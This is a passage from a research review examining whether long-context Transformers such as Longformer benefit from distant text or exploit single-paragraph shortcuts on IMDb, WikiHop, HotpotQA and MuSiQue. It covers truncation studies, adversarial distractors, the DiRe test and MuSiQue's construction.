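| 512 | 30.8 | 54.3 |
| 1,024 | 6.3 | 58.4 |
| 2,048 | 0 | 58.9 |

Raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens added 4.6 points. If this didn't affect the shorter reviews, the model got about 15 more right out of every 100 long ones. At 512 tokens, the model got 45.7% of reviews wrong, and 30.8% of reviews are long. If long and short reviews are equally hard, correcting every error on the long ones would add about 14 points, compared with well under one point for the standard set.

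The labels probably matter as much as the length, because choosing between seven and eight stars can depend on a reservation in the last paragraph. A paper that reports accuracy in the fifties on "IMDb" is using the ten-class collection, so its results don't show how much a long window helps on the two-class one.

Some tasks benefit from more text of any kind. In *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification*, Kirby (2026) trained a ModernBERT model to judge whether two texts have the same author. Accuracy rose from 92.6% with 512 tokens to 98.4% with 4,096. Part of the rise may come from batch size, the number of training examples per step, which Kirby doubled for the 2,048-token run and again for the 4,096-token run. The 512-token and 1,024-token runs had the same batch size, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points between them. An author's habits show up throughout a text, so each extra page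 adds evidence, and the model doesn't have to find a particular passage or combine it with another.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later studies also show that the benefit of reading further depends on the task. Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Limits*, classified laws, parliamentary speeches and news texts in five languages by policy topic. All 40,000 of their test documents had at least 512 tokens, so a lack of long documents did not limit the possible gain. They trained a multilingual Longformer on long documents three times, cutting the text at 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and found no significant difference in the scores. They concluded that the first 512 tokens often reveal the topic.

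Changing the training data and using a larger model both mattered more than the window. A 512-token model that Sebők and colleagues trained on short texts scored an F1 of 0.69 on the long documents, and the same model scored 0.75 when trained on the openings of long documents. A larger 512-token model also beat Longformer. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model with a 128,000-token window, scored 0.70 on a sample of 500 English documents, where the small 512-token model scored 0.94. But GPT-4 Turbo was not trained on the task, so this comparison is weak evidence about context windows.

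Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues (2026) compare more closely matched models in *Polish ModernBERT*. They built Polish models in two sizes, each with a 512-token and an 8,192-token version that share an architecture, vocabulary and number of parameters. The longer version gained less than one point on IMDB, EURLEX and similar established datasets, but about five points on five tasks that they had chosen or built for long documents, such as US Supreme Court opinions and human rights cases.

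That contrast is partly by design, because one stated purpose of the five tasks is to distinguish short-window models from long-window ones. The 8,192-token models also had extra training on long text, so the window is not the only difference. Still, the same pair of models shows a five-point gain on the five tasks and almost none on the older datasets, which is good evidence that the older datasets did not measure an ability that the models had.

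*Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (Cabrera-Diego, 2025) sorted arbitration documents into 18 types from randomly chosen chunks of up to 128 tokens. The median F1 was 0.871 with 20 chunks and 0.898 with 62. Half of the documents have 62 paragraphs or fewer, so 62 chunks often cover most of the text, and the result doesn't show that a random sample is enough. The paper also had no model that read every document in full, so we don't know how sampling affects F1.

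### More text or connections between distant passages?

A long-window model may beat a truncated one because it receives more evidence or because it relates passages that lie far apart. Only the second could be long-range reasoning, and comparing the two models can't separate these causes. Researchers have tried to separate them by changing one part of the long-window model at a time.

Beltagy and colleagues compared input lengths on WikiHop, where Longformer had gained 2.6 points over RoBERTa. Longformer scored 73.8 with 4,096 tokens and five passes through the training data, 73.1 with 2,048 tokens, and 71.7 with 512 tokens and ordinary full attention. The 512-token version still received all the text, but in segments that it processed separately. The 2.1-point difference between the 4,096-token and 512-token versions therefore measures the benefit of processing the text in one piece.

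The published gain of 2.6 points overstates the benefit of processing a document in one piece. Longformer's 75.0 in the main comparison is its score after 15 passes through the training data, while RoBERTa's 72.4 appears in a list of runs that had five passes unless marked otherwise. If RoBERTa had only five, nearly half of the gain came from longer training. Some WikiHop questions also have shortcuts, so even a real benefit from processing the document in one piece may not come from linking passages.

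Global attention affected the score more than the length limit did. When Beltagy and colleagues removed it from a version that scored 72.2, the score fell to 65.5. In WikiHop, global attention links the question and the candidate answers to every part of the input, which helps the model find an answer whether or not that answer depends on several passages.

Dai and colleagues varied the size of Longformer's local attention window while the model still read the whole discharge summary. On the MIMIC-III development set, micro-F1 was 67.9 with a window of 32 tokens and 68.5 with a window of 512, and the smaller window was nearly three times as fast. The marker at the start of the text still had global attention, so it could collect evidence from the whole document. Nearly all of the large gain on MIMIC-III remained when local attention reached only 16 tokens on either side, which suggests that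 the longer input helped by covering more text.

In *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*, Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2022) switched off distant attention on several tasks by splitting the input into fixed-length chunks and running the model on each chunk separately. They compared the results with those of the same kind of model on the full input. On TriviaQA, attention across chunk boundaries did not improve Longformer's F1, which was 63.9 with 512-token chunks, 63.9 with 1,024-token chunks and 63.7 with no chunks.

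Giving the question's tokens global attention then raised the score to 73.0, and the advantage grew with document length. Qin and colleagues attribute this mainly to greater attention to the question. Earlier results from Beltagy and colleagues fit that explanation. Their RoBERTa baseline attached the question to every 512-token segment and scored 74.3 on the same dataset, although differences in training make the two studies hard to compare directly. A model can apparently do well on TriviaQA by processing one segment at a time, as long as each segment includes the question.

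For coreference, the task of grouping mentions of the same person or thing, Qin and colleagues sorted the results by how far apart the mentions were. The Longformer with a longer input did no better on the most distant pairs, where long attention was most likely to help, and it lost more accuracy with distance than the version with short chunks.

Other tasks did benefit. On GovReport, where the model summarises government reports, the version of Longformer that generates text scored 53.9 with 512-token chunks and 56.6 on whole documents. The score, ROUGE, measures word overlap with a summary written by a person. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, Longformer's F1 rose from 8.4 with 512-token chunks to 18.8 on whole papers, and to 28.6 with global attention on the question. But BART, an ordinary model with a limit of 1,024 tokens, scored 26.3. Most of Longformer's 20-point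 improvement only brought it up to the level of a short-window model, so tests that switch off a feature also need a good short-window baseline.

All these tasks require a label, an answer or a summary. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tests whether distant text helps a model predict the next token in a book. It uses PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919 that average about 69,000 tokens. The main model tested, the Routing Transformer, takes in up to 8,192 tokens and had the best published score on PG-19. Most of its layers attend to nearby text, and its top two can also connect distant tokens with similar content.

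The measure is perplexity, where lower is better:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens to predict, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/35 would have a perplexity of 35, which is about what the Routing Transformer achieved.

Sun and colleagues measured perplexity on 220,000 tokens, each near the end of its input, while varying how much earlier text the model received. Perplexity stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens. They then shuffled the distant tokens or replaced them with a passage from another book. As long as the latest 2,000 tokens stayed intact, changing up to 6,000 earlier ones had almost no effect on overall perplexity. Shuffling the distant text made the predictions slightly better.

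Distant text did help in a few cases that the averages hide. About a tenth of the tokens had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and perplexity on these kept falling as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. The model could also count chapters. In one novel, the heading "Chapter IV" came 2,300 tokens before the point where the model had to predict "Chapter V". When the researchers changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the model became far less likely to predict the right number. Extra context helped more with novels and other continuous books than with magazines and textbooks.

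A flat perplexity curve may only mean that few words in a book depend on what happened ten pages earlier. Sun and colleagues therefore also gave the Routing Transformer a passage and six possible 128-token continuations to choose from, five of them from elsewhere in the same book. Text beyond the latest 2,000 tokens did not improve its choices, and the model often preferred continuations that were obviously wrong. This suggests a weakness in the model as well as in perplexity as a measure. The model had 490 million parameters and dates from 2021, so the result may not hold for current models.

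A model may also fail to use distant text because its training never required it. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tests the effects of window size and training separately. The experiment widened a classifier's window from 512 to 2,048 tokens on identical inputs, in which the evidence sat among irrelevant text. The wider window raised accuracy by 6.2 points for the model as released, 3.4 points after further training on short inputs and 21.6 points after further training on long ones. The model trained further on long inputs beat the one trained further on short inputs by 27.6 points when the evidence was fully inside the window, but the two were level when the window cut the evidence off.

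A flat score across window sizes is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a document is useless, unless the model was trained on documents of that length. Sebők and colleagues did train on long documents at each length they tested, so their result is stronger evidence. The 21.6-point gain also has limits, because the irrelevant text in the tests was the same kind of office boilerplate as in the training data, and the benefit faded on inputs longer than those the model had trained on.

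## Can HotpotQA questions be answered from a single paragraph?

Most HotpotQA questions can probably be answered from a single paragraph, although crowd workers were told to make each question depend on two. Min and colleagues estimated a far higher share than the 6% Yang and colleagues had found, because they also considered the eight distractor paragraphs, which often contain no other plausible answer. If one paragraph is enough, a long-window model doesn't benefit from seeing both gold paragraphs.

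### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues built a model, single-paragraph BERT, that cannot combine information from different paragraphs because it reads each one separately. It runs ten times for each question, once per paragraph, and produces four scores each time. Three are for the possible forms of the answer, which are "yes", "no" and a stretch of text copied from the paragraph. The fourth is a no-answer score, which is trained towards 0 for the paragraph that contains the answer and towards 1 for the others. The model returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. Each input has at most 300 tokens, including the question.

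On HotpotQA's validation questions, this model scored an F1 of 67.08. The best distractor-setting score on the public leaderboard in March 2019 was 69.76, from BERT Plus. The leaderboard uses a separate hidden test set, but this probably matters little, since the original HotpotQA baseline scored 58.28 on the validation questions and 58.99 on the hidden ones.

Later systems scored well above 67. By 2020, the leading system had an answer F1 of 82.2 and the larger version of Longformer had 81.3, according to Beltagy and colleagues. Some of those 14 or 15 points may come from combining paragraphs. But the later systems also started from larger pretrained models than the small BERT in the 2019 test, and a larger model might have done better with a single paragraph too. The score of 67 is therefore a low estimate of how well a model can do with one paragraph.

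### The bonobo question

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal protected by a nature reserve, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala. The reader is meant to learn from the paragraph on the Lomako Forest Reserve that the animal is the bonobo, and then from the paragraph on the bonobo that it was "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee".

The tf-idf search supplied the other eight paragraphs, all of which contain the phrase "Réserve Naturelle". They describe several reserves, a national park, a commune in the south of France and some small islands. Two mention tortoises or goats, but none is about an animal.

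A single-paragraph model can therefore answer the question without the reserve paragraph. Only one of the ten paragraphs mentions an animal with a former name, and the words "formerly called" come just before that name, so the model can return it without connecting Lomako with bonobos. If a paragraph about another renamed animal replaced one of the island paragraphs, there would be two candidates, and the model would need the reserve paragraph to choose between them.

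### Why one paragraph is often enough

HotpotQA calls questions of this type bridge questions, because an entity (here the bonobo) links the two paragraphs. Min and colleagues gave 200 of them to graduate students in language processing. One group had all ten paragraphs and scored an F1 of 87.37. A different group had all but the gold paragraph that didn't contain the answer, and scored 82.06. So people scored only about five points lower without a paragraph the question was supposed to require. The gap is approximate, because some students may already have known some of the answers and the two groups may have differed in ability.

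To find out why, they sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account.

- **Weak distractors (35%).** Only one paragraph offers the right type of answer. One question asks which government position an actress held, and identifies her by a film role. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so the film doesn't matter.
- **Redundant evidence (26%).** Part of the question is enough to find the answer. One question asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and adds that he became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had one founder, so a reader can ignore the shipbuilding.
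- **Not compositional (8%).** A single sentence contains everything the question asks for, such as the release date of an album.
- **Multi-hop (27%).** One question asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology. The distractors include other universities, so a reader has to find out which one was his.

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. One paragraph is thus enough to answer 69 of the 100 questions. The standard error for a sample of this size is nearly 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference from 6%.

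Much of the disagreement seems to come from different definitions. The 8% of questions with no second step is close to the 6% that Yang and colleagues estimated. The other 61 questions have two parts, but a reader can answer them without working through both. Papers that adopted the dataset tended to judge questions by their wording. *Cognitive Graph for Multi-Hop Reading Comprehension at Scale* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) described every development and test question as a hard multi-hop case.

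Min and colleagues also tested how much of the question the model needs by cutting each one to five tokens, starting from the question word. Single-paragraph BERT still scored 52.13, about 15 points below its score on full questions. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", which mentions neither the animal nor the reserve. Those five words would probably still be enough, since only one of the ten paragraphs mentions a former name.

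A correct answer from this model doesn't always mean that one paragraph was sufficient, because the model will sometimes guess correctly when two or three paragraphs offer an answer of the right type. Min and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often it happens.

### Comparison questions mostly do need both paragraphs

Min and colleagues used automatic rules to sort HotpotQA's comparison questions by type of comparison. The table gives single-paragraph BERT's results for each type. The rules could not classify another 2% of the questions.

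| Type of comparison question | Example | Share (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | Which of two writers was born first? | 45 | 54.46 |
| May need both | Are two things both magazines? | 36 | 56.16 |
| Needs one | Which of two writers was from England? | 17 | 70.54 |

The question about the writers' birth dates requires both dates. For the magazine question, a reader who learns that one of the two is not a magazine can answer "no" at once, but otherwise has to check the other. One writer's paragraph is enough for the question about England, because if he was not from England, the answer must be the other writer.

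Most comparison questions have two possible answers, so the single-paragraph model's score of about 55 is close to guessing. This is good evidence that these questions need two facts. But the facts are usually short and easy to find, so the questions don't necessarily need a long window.

### Harder distractors

Weak distractors account for 35% of the bridge questions, so better distractors might repair the dataset. To test this, Min and colleagues ran single-paragraph BERT on the 50 paragraphs that ranked highest in a tf-idf search for each question. They kept the eight with the lowest no-answer scores, those the model scored as most likely to contain an answer, as new distractors. Fewer than 10% of these were in the original set. In a stricter version, they first limited the 50 paragraphs to those about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, such as a person.

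| Distractors in the test | F1, trained on original distractors | F1, retrained on adversarial distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Adversarial | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Adversarial, same type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The model's score fell by 20 points with the new distractors and by 26 with the stricter ones. Retraining recovered about two-thirds of each loss, although the retrained model still could not combine paragraphs. The initial fall was therefore due more to unfamiliar distractors than to a need for multi-hop reasoning, and Min and colleagues concluded that finding a small set of distractors that forces such reasoning was still an open problem.

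Part of the recovery was to be expected, because about a third of the bridge questions are simple or have redundant evidence, and these don't need two paragraphs whichever distractors are used. The retrained model may also have learned to recognise the kind of paragraph that the selection method produces. It scored eight points lower than the original model on the original distractors, so retraining did not make it better overall.

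### Searching all of Wikipedia

HotpotQA also has an open-domain setting, in which the system gets only the question and must search Wikipedia for the evidence. There, single-paragraph BERT scored 38.40 after further training on misleading search results, while the best system in Min and colleagues' comparison scored 48.87. They mostly blame the search for their model's low score. The bonobo question doesn't contain the word "bonobo", so a search by shared words fails to return the paragraph with the answer.

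They tested this explanation by changing which paragraphs the model received. Increasing the number of retrieved paragraphs from 10 to 500 raised the score only from 38.40 to 39.12. Adding the gold paragraphs to those 500 raised it to 53.12, so missing paragraphs had lowered the score by 14 points.

But 53.12 is still 14 points below the 67.08 that the model scored with ten paragraphs, and missing evidence can't explain that half of the drop. The model probably lost those points because it had to choose among 500 paragraphs, which more often contain several answers of the right type. Min and colleagues emphasise that a model reading one paragraph at a time still scored 53.12 with 500 distractors, so even that many did not force it to combine paragraphs.

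Later work supports the idea that the answer paragraph is the harder one to find. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) examined 543 bridge questions with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. It reports that similarity to the question separated the linking paragraph from the distractors with a score of 0.927, compared with 0.796 for the paragraph containing the answer. For comparison questions, which name both subjects, there was almost no difference between the gold paragraphs.

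The system that scored 48.87 was Cognitive Graph, from Ding and colleagues. It starts by reading the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article for each thing the question names. It then picks out further names to look up and repeats the process until it has enough candidates. For the bonobo question, such a system could read about the reserve, find the word "bonobo" and then fetch that article. The question's author intended these two steps, but the system takes them as part of its search. At each step it reads one new paragraph and the sentences that led to it, so even this approach does not rely on a long window.

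### One sentence at a time, or no text at all

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, independently reached a similar conclusion with a different test. Their models score each sentence separately against the question and choose the one most likely to contain the answer, but don't have to extract the answer itself. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model chose a sentence containing the answer. It includes SQuAD, a set of ordinary questions about single passages, for comparison.

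| Model | WikiHop | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 6.5 | 5.4 | 22.1 |
| Simple sentence model | 60.9 | 45.4 | 70.0 |
| Stronger sentence model | 66.1 | 57.2 | 88.0 |

The stronger model compares each word of a sentence with the words of the question. It found the right sentence for more than half the questions in both multi-hop datasets, without using information from other sentences.

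Wording shared by the question and the answer sentence explains many of these successes. One HotpotQA question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended steps are to identify the company as the Oberoi Group and then find that its head office is in Delhi. But the sentence that contains "Delhi" also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can match it to the question directly.

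Chen and Durrett warn that their method may overstate how well a single-sentence model would do on HotpotQA, because a sentence sometimes contains several plausible answers and the model would need other text to choose between them. They think this affects only a minority of questions.

Their result for WikiHop is more surprising. WikiHop is a multiple-choice test in which each question asks for a missing fact, such as a person's employer. A model they trained on only the questions and candidate answers chose the right answer 59.7% of the time. Published systems that also read the passages scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%. A baseline from the original WikiHop paper that involves no learning scored 38.8%.

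The candidate list makes it possible to answer HotpotQA questions from a single paragraph. In one question about a person's employer, only one candidate is an organisation that could employ anyone. A model can learn which types of answer fit a question and eliminate the other candidates. Other regularities in the data may also help.

Chen and Durrett then converted HotpotQA to the same multiple-choice format by adding nine randomly chosen names to each correct answer. A model that saw no paragraphs picked the right option 68.0% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Two models that read the paragraphs scored only 70.0% and 68.8%. The random names were probably easier to rule out than carefully chosen ones would be. Chen and Durrett advise researchers to prefer questions whose answers come from the text itself, and to test a model without the passages on any multiple-choice dataset.

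### What this means for WikiHop as a test of long context

Beltagy and colleagues treated WikiHop as a dataset that needs long context and attributed Longformer's gain there to reasoning over the whole input. The result without passages makes that interpretation doubtful.

Longformer scored 73.8 on the same development set where a much weaker model scored 59.7 without the passages. The passages therefore added at most about 14 points, and perhaps fewer, since a stronger model without them would probably have scored above 59.7. The longer window accounts for about two of those points. Without global attention, Longformer scored 65.5, less than six points above the model with no passages.

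The 512-token version of Longformer had the same candidate lists, so the shortcut does not account for that two-point gain. But it makes WikiHop a weaker test of long-range reasoning, since a model can answer many of the questions by eliminating candidates. It may also help to explain why the longer window helped so little on WikiHop's long inputs.

### Longformer's small gain on HotpotQA

Beltagy and colleagues attribute Longformer's small gain on HotpotQA, 0.9 points over RoBERTa, to the supporting-fact labels, which help a model to find the right paragraphs and then read locally. Their system does this in two stages. Longformer first reads the question and all ten paragraphs as one text and scores each paragraph for relevance. The system keeps at most five paragraphs that score above a threshold. A second Longformer then reads these and picks out the answer and the supporting sentences,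 which must come from exactly two paragraphs because every HotpotQA question has two gold paragraphs.

The two-stage version beat a single-stage one by about 4.2 points of joint F1, more than four times the gain over RoBERTa. Beltagy and colleagues attribute this to the first stage removing distracting text. Giving the model less text therefore helped more than giving it a longer window. At the median length of 1,227 tokens, five of the ten paragraphs total roughly 600 tokens, so the second stage often had little more to read than RoBERTa could process at once.

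The labels are only part of the explanation, because single-paragraph BERT answered well when trained with just the answer and the paragraph that contained it. But joint F1 also counts the supporting sentences, and a model that used only the bonobo paragraph would miss the support in the paragraph about the reserve. Shortcuts can explain good answers, while the labels help to explain how a model finds the other paragraph without using it to reach the answer. That paragraph is often easy to find because it tends to share names with the question, such as "Lomako" here.

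### Did the models take the shortcut?

The single-paragraph BERT results show that a model could answer a question with a shortcut from one paragraph, but Longformer, with all the text available, may still have used both relevant paragraphs. The benchmark score is the same either way, so it is equally weak evidence for and against multi-hop reasoning. Finding out how a particular model reached its answers requires testing that model.

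One way to test whether a system follows the intermediate steps is to ask about them separately. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How…*, split 1,000 bridge questions into two simpler questions each, and people checked the results. One original question asks when Guns N' Roses promoted a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. The first sub-question asks for the film (*End of Days*), and the second asks for the year of the promotion. One system correctly answered 1999 to the full question but named *True Lies* as the film.

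Tang and colleagues tested three leading systems. Each system got at least one sub-question wrong for 49.8% to 60.4% of the full questions it answered correctly. These figures count an answer as correct only if it matches the right answer exactly. When they also accepted near matches, such as an answer that left out the word "film" in brackets, the range fell to about 38% to 49%.

Not all of these failures are signs of a shortcut. Between a third and a half of them, under exact matching, involved a wrong answer to the second sub-question. That sub-question has the same answer as the full question, so a system that had jumped straight to the right paragraph should get it right. These failures look more like sensitivity to wording. Cases in which the system got the second sub-question right and the first wrong make up 30% to 33% of the correct answers. They are better evidence that systems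 skip the first step, though a system might also identify the film when answering the full question but not when asked about it separately.

In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) repeated the test with Llama-2-13B, a general language model that they had not trained on HotpotQA. About 20% of its correct answers came with at least one wrong sub-answer. They counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 0.5, a more lenient rule than exact matching, so the model's advantage over the older systems is smaller than it appears. For 25% of all questions, the model answered both sub-questions correctly but got the full question wrong.

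Llama-2-13B scored an F1 of 44.2 when the linking paragraph was missing, compared with 68.7 on ordinary questions. The two question sets differed, so the gap is only approximate, but the model could evidently answer many questions without a paragraph they were meant to require.

Bhuiya and colleagues also tested models with misleading evidence. They changed a detail in the question and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs that led to a false answer. One question asks for the capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. The false paragraphs describe a different arena, where the team supposedly played its *playoff* games, and give its capacity. These paragraphs replaced ordinary distractors, so each question still came with ten paragraphs. People had no difficulty finding the right answer.

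Every model tested did worse. GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2 to 52.7, and a Longformer trained on HotpotQA fell from 82.1 to 62.2. Earlier distractors, which only imitated the question's wording, had not hurt the general language models.

In one version of the test, all the false paragraphs imitated the paragraph with the answer, so they did not form a complete chain of evidence. This hurt the general language models less than complete false chains did, but Longformer scored about the same, 61.0 without complete chains and 62.2 overall. Bhuiya and colleagues take this as a sign that models trained on HotpotQA match words and pay little attention to how the paragraphs connect. Longformer still answered most questions correctly after a fall of 20 points, so it may combine paragraphs on some of them, but this test can't identify which ones.

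Newer models can often answer HotpotQA questions without any paragraphs, because they have learned the facts in training. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o gave the exact answer to 41% of HotpotQA questions with no text provided. In a similar test in *GRASP* (Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored an F1 of 53.2 on HotpotQA and 29.1 on MuSiQue, a later multi-hop dataset.

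## Can multi-hop questions be built so that one paragraph is not enough?

Careful question design can make the single-paragraph shortcut much less useful, but has not removed it. On MuSiQue, a 2022 dataset designed to require linked steps, a single-paragraph model scored an F1 of 32.0, about half what a model of the same kind scored on HotpotQA. However, MuSiQue's inputs are short, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model can use distant text.

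### Paragraphs that make the shortcut fail

Min and colleagues found that a model can adapt to harder distractors by training on them. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, published the same year, Jiang and Bansal (2019) examined 50 bridge questions and found a shortcut in 26. They then tried a more targeted repair, writing a false answer that a model taking the shortcut would find.

One example asks which city is home to the headquarters of the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer. One gold paragraph names the employer, Tata Consultancy Services, and the other places its headquarters in Mumbai. No other paragraph mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" without knowing where Warrier worked.

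Jiang and Bansal copied the paragraph with the answer, then replaced the answer with a similar word and the company's name with an unrelated title. In the copy, an Indian IT company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited has its headquarters in Delhi instead of Mumbai. A model that looks for any headquarters now finds two cities, while a model that identifies Warrier's employer still gets Mumbai. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered questions by hand and found none in which the false answer had become valid.

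The table shows four models' exact match scores, the percentage of answers identical to the correct one. The two-step models can focus on a different part of the question at each step.

| Model | Original test | With false paragraphs | With false paragraphs, after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| One-step, trained with supporting-fact labels | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
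| Two-step | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step, trained with supporting-fact labels | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

The one-step model lost more than a third of its correct answers. In 96% of the cases where a false paragraph made the model switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer included text from a false paragraph. This is fairly direct evidence that the model had been using the shortcut.

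After training on false paragraphs, the two models with supporting-fact labels did as well on the altered test as they had on the original. They may have learned to link the paragraphs, or only to recognise the false ones. A randomly chosen title would appear nowhere else in the input, which could give a false paragraph away, so Jiang and Bansal added a genuine paragraph containing each false title. But a model could still learn to reject odd text, such as a paragraph saying that a street circuit sells IT services.

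Some questions cannot be fixed by adding false paragraphs. One asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence about *The Babadook* identifies the film as her debut and names its producers. No false paragraph can force a second step without contradicting the real one. Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to keep the last step vague. For example, "what government position" gives a model less to match than "voted by the IFFHS in 1992".

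### Measuring disconnected reasoning

False paragraphs can show that a model takes shortcuts, but not how much of its score depends on them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, proposed a way to estimate that share for any model. They call the fault disconnected reasoning, in which a model finds each fact separately without using one to choose another.

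One example question is "Which country gained independence in the year the Cold War started?" A reader who connects the facts finds the year, 1947, and then looks for a country that became independent that year. A model that doesn't connect them looks for any country with an independence date and, separately, for any sentence about the start of the Cold War. If the input has only one of each, the model still returns the right answer (India) and the right supporting facts.

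The DiRe test, short for "disconnected reasoning", works as follows for a question with two gold paragraphs:

1. Make two copies of the input. Each keeps the distractors but only one of the gold paragraphs.
2. Run the model on each copy separately.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers the model is more confident about. For supporting facts, merge the two lists.
4. Score the combined result, and compare it with the model's score on the full input. For each question, the lower of the two is the part that disconnected reasoning can explain.

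The model never receives both gold paragraphs at once, so it cannot have connected them. The bonobo question from HotpotQA would fail this test. A model can confidently answer "pygmy chimpanzee" from the bonobo paragraph alone and has no good candidate from the reserve paragraph alone, so its more confident answer is the correct one.

There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n gold paragraphs into two groups, which is three for three paragraphs and seven for four. The test counts an answer as disconnected if any of these divisions produces it.

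Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a 2019 Transformer that could take in all ten HotpotQA paragraphs. By their estimate, 54.4 points of its 71.9 answer F1, or 76%, came from disconnected reasoning and only 17.5 from connecting facts. A much simpler model, which scored 60.2, got roughly the same number of points from connecting facts, so nearly all of XLNet's improvement over it came from disconnected reasoning.

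The supporting-fact labels did not prevent shortcuts. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the divided inputs, it still identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2. A model can therefore also gain joint F1 on HotpotQA without connecting the two paragraphs.

They checked the test on a version of XLNet that processes one paragraph at a time. Its scores on the full and divided inputs were nearly identical, as expected for a model that cannot combine paragraphs. Training briefly on the divided inputs, to rule out an effect of unfamiliar text, also made little difference. The 76% is still an estimate, because a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck on the divided input, and the test counts that as disconnected reasoning.

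Trivedi and colleagues also used the idea to make the dataset harder. They turned each question into three versions, one with both gold paragraphs and two that each lack one of them. A model has to predict whether each version contains enough information, and it scores zero on the question if any of the three predictions is wrong. An XLNet model trained specifically for disconnected reasoning scored 59.8 on HotpotQA's answers and 40.7 on the harder dataset.

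On a measure that combines answers and supporting sentences, the disconnected score, which a model can get without connecting facts, was 47 with the false paragraphs from Jiang and Bansal, 36 with the three-version test and 33 with both. The repairs help, and they work better together, but a model can still get a third of the available points without connecting facts.

### MuSiQue: joining single questions

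MuSiQue, released in 2022 by the group that made the DiRe test, builds its questions by joining simple questions with known answers into chains. HotpotQA's crowd workers had started from pairs of paragraphs instead.

MuSiQue builds multi-hop questions by joining simple ones, which come from five existing datasets based on Wikipedia, according to *ConRAG* (2026). Two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is a name that appears in the second. The joined question is kept only if a model cannot answer any later part without the answer to the part before it. For example, to answer "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", a reader needs to find the place before looking up its currency. MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions with two to four steps, and each comes with 20 paragraphs.

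The creators removed individual safeguards to measure each one's effect. The table gives answer F1 for a single-paragraph model and for a Longformer that reads all 20 paragraphs.

| Version of MuSiQue | Single-paragraph model | Longformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finished dataset | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Without the check that each step needs the one before | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| With an ordinary random split into training and test sets | 85.1 | 87.3 |

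The random split has the largest effect because one simple question can appear in several chains. If some of those chains are in the training set, a model can memorise parts of the test. HotpotQA did not have this problem because its workers wrote each question from scratch.

The choice of distractors also matters. In HotpotQA, a model given the paragraphs without the question identified the supporting ones with an F1 of 67.6, so they evidently differ from the distractors in some recognisable way. MuSiQue takes its distractors from the supporting paragraphs of other simple questions, and the same kind of model scored 0.0 on it.

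The next table compares the two datasets. The models trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions to make the comparison fairer. The same crowd workers answered 125 questions from each dataset.

| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Longformer, all paragraphs at once | 72.9 | 42.3 |
| Model that selects paragraphs, then answers | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Model that answers one step at a time | not tested | 49.8 |
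| Single-paragraph model | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Model trained for disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 37.8 |
| Question only | 19.6 | 4.6 |

MuSiQue is clearly harder to answer by shortcut than HotpotQA, but ordinary models' scores fell almost as far as the shortcut scores did. The disconnected model reached 92% of the paragraph-selecting model's score on HotpotQA and still 80% on MuSiQue. MuSiQue's main advantage is that people beat the disconnected model by 40 points, compared with 16 on HotpotQA, so a model that connects facts has much more to gain there.

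Some of MuSiQue's difficulty could be artificial, because Transformer models filtered out the questions that were easy for Transformers. MuSiQue tested this with an older type of network, which scored only 13.6.

Of all the repairs, pairing each question with an unanswerable twin does the most to keep single-paragraph models from scoring well. A stricter edition does this by adding a version of each question whose context lacks a needed paragraph. A model gets credit only if it answers the original and marks the twin as unanswerable. The single-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on the test set, since it often receives the same paragraph for both twins and can't distinguish them. Longformer's score fell from 40.7 to 24.0.

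### Connected reasoning over a short distance

MuSiQue was designed to test whether a model connects facts, without regard to the distance between them. Seven of its paragraphs come to about 1,100 wordpieces, so all twenty come to about 3,100. That fits in Longformer's window and takes up about 2% of a 128,000-token window.

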